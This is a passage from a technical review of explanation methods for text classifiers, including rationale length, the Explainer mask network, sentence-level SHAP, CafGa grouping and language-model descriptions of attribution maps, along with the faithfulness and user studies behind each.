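A shorter rationale can omit evidence that a reader needs to check the classifier. In one of Chrysostomou and Aletras's examples, a classifier had to decide how a treatment affected patients' scores at 12 months, and wrongly answered that the scores had increased significantly. The fixed-length rationale included the statement that the two sides did not differ at 12 months. The shorter one ended before that statement, at a passage about better scores at 3 months. Chrysostomou and Aletras prefer the shorter rationale because it relates directly to the prediction, but the statement it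 omits shows that the prediction was wrong. Both rationales had perfect scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, so neither measure could reveal this difference.

They tested no readers, arguing that people can judge only plausibility. Shen and colleagues did test readers, showing them only the selected words, and found that the benefit of longer rationales did not level off until they reached about 40% of the text.

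### Training a second network to make the mask

Berman and colleagues train a second network to produce a smoother map instead of cutting down a finished one. They adapted the method from an earlier one for images. The second network, called the Explainer, reads the sequence and gives each token a value between 0 and 1 for every class. The program multiplies the token's whole embedding by that value and passes the result to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed.

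The Explainer learns by minimising the sum of four terms.

| Term | What makes it larger |
|---|---|
| Classification | The classifier gets the masked sequence wrong |
| Entropy | The classifier can still tell the class from what the mask hid |
| Area | The mask values are high on average, or the visible area falls outside set limits |
| Smoothness | Neighbouring tokens have different values |

To compute the entropy term, the program applies the inverted mask, 1 − m, and measures how close the classifier's probabilities are to uniform. The smoothness term adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and divides by the length of the sequence. Mask values of 1, 0, 1, 0 have differences that add up to 3, while those of 1, 1, 0, 0 add up to 1. This term therefore pushes the Explainer towards masks with a few long stretches.

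Berman and colleagues' formula implies that the entropy term pushes towards showing everything, although they write that it pushes towards hiding everything. A mask that shows the whole sequence leaves nothing in the remainder, which satisfies the entropy term perfectly and the classification term too. Only the area term pushes the mask values down. They gave all four terms equal weight, following the image method, so a heavier weight on area might have produced sparser masks.

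The classifier assigns DNA sequences to 4 superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. The table shows its balanced accuracy, which gives every class the same weight.

| What the classifier received | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Masked sequence | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
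| Inverted rounded mask | 44.9% | 26.2% | 4.9% |

The classifier kept nearly all of its accuracy on the masked sequences, but the mask hid little. Its mean value was 0.73, and two-thirds of its values were above 0.5. Rounding the values removed about a third of the tokens completely and lowered genus accuracy by 29 points, so the classifier needed information in the graded values. A reader who sees only dark and pale stretches sees something close to the rounded mask, which preserves much less of the classifier's accuracy.

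The remainder was also informative. The inverted masks reached a balanced accuracy of 47% for superkingdoms and 28% for phyla, compared with 25% and about 2% for guessing. They showed less of the sequence than the original masks, so part of the gap in accuracy between the two could come from the amount shown. A comparison with random masks of the same density would have separated this effect from the choice of tokens, but Berman and colleagues don't report one.

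The average mask also had peaks at the same positions across the test sequences. The February preprint attributes this to how the researchers prepared the data. In the journal version, from May 2026, Berman and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the important tokens tend to be in the same places. The preprint's explanation would make the map less trustworthy, because an Explainer that has learned positions can highlight them regardless of what the tokens there contain.

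Training uses the mask for the correct class, even when the classifier predicted a different one. To understand a mistake, a developer should look at the mask for the wrongly predicted class, which the Explainer also produces.

The Explainer's clearest advantage is speed. After about 16 hours of training, it produced masks for more than 103,000 sequences in 20 minutes, while LIME needed 26 seconds per sequence for each level of classification. Berman and colleagues judge their masks easier to interpret than LIME's maps, but they did not test this with readers.

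### Scores for phrases and sentences

A developer can also give one score to a whole phrase or sentence. Zafar and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The indirect way adds up the scores of the words in the group, which they allow only for methods whose scores satisfy completeness, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. The direct way treats each sentence as a single unit and removes it as a whole.

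Adding up the word scores in each sentence can give different results from scoring the sentences directly. Suppose a classifier returns 1 if a text contains three particular words and 0 otherwise, and a text has two of them in one sentence and the third in another. Each word has a Shapley value of ⅓, so adding up the word scores gives the sentences ⅔ and ⅓. Scoring the sentences directly gives each ½, because the classifier needs both. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, but the first summarises the word map, while the second measures the effect of removing whole sentences.

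The direct way also needs far fewer runs of the model. A review of 10 sentences has 1,024 subsets of sentences, fewer than the roughly 2,000 masked texts that the SHAP software uses by default, so the program can compute exact values. This helps explain why Zafar and colleagues also found sentence maps more consistent than token maps when they computed each map ten times on the same BERT classifier. The overlap between runs was 62 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens on IMDB reviews, and 12 points higher on the much longer Wikipedia articles. When they instead added up token scores, sentence maps often varied more than token maps.

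A sentence score doesn't show how each word contributed. The sample review "Dull plot, superb acting." is one sentence that scores +1.8 for "positive", even though "dull" counted against that label. If one word scores +2 and another −2, they cancel and the whole sentence looks irrelevant. It is also unclear whether readers do better with sentences, since Zafar and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between highlighted sentences and highlighted words.

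Hierarchical methods offer several levels of detail. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that repeatedly splits a text into smaller groups and scores each one. A later method also allows groups of words that aren't next to each other. Neither works well on long texts. A third method, MExGen, scores large units such as paragraphs first and then splits only the highest-scoring one. This saves a lot of computation but can miss important words elsewhere. For example, a paragraph in which strong evidence for and against the label cancels out would score near zero, so MExGen would not split it.

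CafGa lets users choose the groups. They start with words, sentences or paragraphs and can then select any phrase to score separately. CafGa removes groups at random, asks the language model for ten answers to each altered text, and records how often the answer matches the one being explained. It then runs KernelSHAP to score the groups. To check the scores, it plots how quickly the answer changes as it removes or restores the highest-scoring groups.

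In the worked example, GPT-4o-mini advises a customer against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer won't eat raw meat. When each sentence was treated as a group, the two relevant sentences scored highest. The user then split off phrases such as "signature and only dish" and found that this detail mattered. The fidelity score, the area enclosed by the perturbation curve, rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

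Some of that rise is expected, because the program measures how many words it has removed, and a five-word phrase uses up less of the text than the sentence around it. Boyle and colleagues also conclude that the model followed the correct reasoning, but the scores show only that the answer depended on those phrases, not how the model combined them. A user who keeps regrouping until the expected phrase is highlighted may just confirm what they already believed. The fidelity score is meant to guard against this, though Boyle and colleagues concede that it is partly circular because it removes text just as the attribution method does.

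Ten people tried CafGa, six of whom had experience with machine learning. On a scale from 1 to 7, the experienced users gave it 5.0 for ease of use and the novices 3.0, but the novices gave it 6.3 for helping them understand the model. Four experts then compared the participants' maps with maps from MExGen and from PartitionSHAP, an automatic method that also groups words. On average across five kinds of task, the experts found the human-made groups most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%.

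This result is promising but tentative, because there were only four judges. They chose the map that seemed most informative, but Boyle and colleagues didn't check whether it helped the judges predict the model's decisions or find its mistakes. Grouping by hand also takes time, so it suits a few important texts better than thousands a day.

Researchers are also starting to apply grouping to models that write text instead of choosing a label. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts sufficiency to these models by prompting the model with only the selected sentences and checking whether the new output still supports the original statement.

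### Putting the map into words

A description replaces the colours with a statement such as "the words 'superb' and 'acting' counted most towards 'positive'". Feldhus and colleagues compared two ways of writing these descriptions from integrated-gradients maps for BERT. In the first, a program searched for high-scoring words and phrases and put them into fixed templates. In the second, they gave GPT-3.5 the text with a score in brackets after every word and asked for an explanation.

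Ten people trained in computational linguistics guessed the classifier's label from the text and an explanation, and rated how easy the explanation was to understand.

| | Coloured map | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, film reviews | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct guesses, news | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Ease, film reviews (1 to 7) | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
| Ease, news (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

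People liked the GPT-3.5 texts best by a wide margin. They valued the summaries and the links to general knowledge, which didn't come from the map. In a questionnaire, they rated the templates higher for being concise and quick to read, at 4.00 out of 5 compared with 2.38 for GPT-3.5.

The best-liked texts, written by GPT-3.5, were not fully faithful to the scores. They described some of the lowest-scoring words as important, and in one review GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Only 72.5% of its texts on film reviews interpreted negative scores correctly, compared with 100% on news. A likely reason is that it confused a negative score, which means evidence against the label, with the label "negative".

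The high rate of correct guesses on film reviews is also hard to attribute to the map, because GPT-3.5 had access to the predicted label when it wrote its texts. Feldhus and colleagues deleted the label and close synonyms from those texts, but a sentence about what "the reviewer enjoyed" still reveals the label.

Newer language models make fewer mistakes when they describe scores. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several models on SHAP scores for tabular data and found that more expensive models were generally more faithful. Mistral Large stated 81% to 97% of the signs correctly, depending on the dataset, and 72% to 85% of the ranks. In a third of the cases from a dataset of students' exam results, the top three features all pointed towards a pass. In these cases, Mistral Large and a smaller model wrongly presented favourable features as risks, perhaps because a balanced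 account is expected to include risks.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that a fluent but wrong description may do more harm than a confusing table. The paper concerns credit decisions, where a pipeline built as the literature recommends failed even a minimal check of faithfulness, and it favours adding a separate step to verify the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes such a step. One language model writes the description, and another extracts the rank, sign and value it implies for each feature. The program then compares these with the SHAP table and reports any errors.

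Text maps can have similar checks. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool that sends a picture of the map and a short list of its main scores to a model that can read images, which then writes a description. The model also lists the factual claims in its description, and the program checks them against the scores where it can. Of 204 claims about attribution maps, 181 (89%) passed. The tool shows users which claims failed. However, the model that wrote the description also helps to judge the claims that involve no numbers.

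Eighteen computer science students tried ELIA. They rated the page with the attribution map lowest for ease of use, even though it came with a description. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly and experts 100%, which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the descriptions narrowed the gap between the two groups. But the questions may have been easy, and no group used ELIA without the descriptions.

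All these checks compare the verbal description with the map. If the map is unfaithful to the classifier, an accurate description will repeat the map's errors in clearer language.

Researchers are also trying to train language models to explain their own decisions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds the training examples from the single most influential word that an attribution method finds. This is top-k with k = 1, so the examples contain no evidence against the decision and no combinations of words.

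### A short view first

A developer can let readers choose how much of an explanation to see by displaying it in stages. Springer and Whittaker propose that their mood-rating tool first show only the overall rating, with a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" The first press would show one sentence about the method, the next a few words with large contributions, and further presses the remaining words and details of the training data. They built only a simple version, in which one press coloured all the scored words. One participant who pressed it wanted to press again and was disappointed that there was nothing more to see.

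Evidence on whether staging works is limited. Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, tested short explanations for recommendations on a simulated smartwatch. Their 44 participants saw no explanation, a full written one, or a short one made of labelled items such as the person's activity and goal. In a fourth version, the short explanation appeared automatically when the system's confidence was low and on request otherwise.

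The short explanations reduced the time people took to act and the effort of reading, but people were less satisfied with them than with the full text because they lacked detail. Trust and satisfaction were lower when the short explanations appeared only at low confidence or on request than when they were always visible. Participants liked the control but not the extra work. People accepted more recommendations when the short explanations were always visible, which is an improvement only if the recommendations were good. These explanations came from a language model's account of its own reasoning, so the results may not carry over to coloured words.

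*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested showing people three kinds of chart about a model, either one after another or all together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly (p = 0.38), but each group had only ten people, and everyone eventually saw all the charts. Experts were more likely than novices to find the explanations incomplete, which gives some support to offering more detail to those who want it.

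A bigger problem is that people may not ask for detail when they need it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants often did not read explanations closely, and their attention depended on how surprising the AI's suggestion was. If a reader and a classifier make the same mistake, the label won't surprise the reader, who probably won't open the full map. So the first view has to show the strongest evidence against the label, or at least a notice that such evidence exists.

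### Quick decisions, audits and debugging

A moderator with 30 seconds per message can't study 200 shades of colour. A reasonable display would show the strongest word or phrase on each side and the total weight of the hidden words, as long as the full message stays readable. A template can put this in a sentence without inventing anything. A language model's description would be nicer to read, but a moderator has no time to check it for a reversed sign.

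An auditor who must establish why a classifier made a decision needs the complete list of scores, including the small ones, and the method and baseline that produced them. Summaries can help the auditor navigate the list. The rule for shortening it should be fixed in advance and the same for every text, so that no one can choose the grouping that makes a decision look best. The shorter rationale in the medical example dropped the sentence that contradicted the classifier, and an auditor would need to see that sentence.

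Developers looking for faults often need the words that a good summary would leave out. Feldhus and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's descriptions focused less on high-scoring words that seem unintuitive, such as function words. If a classifier relies on full stops or on the word "the", such a description could hide the problem, while a plain top-k map would put those tokens at the top. Custom groups help once the developer has a suspicion, because the program can, for example, remove all the full stops together and measure how far the class score falls.
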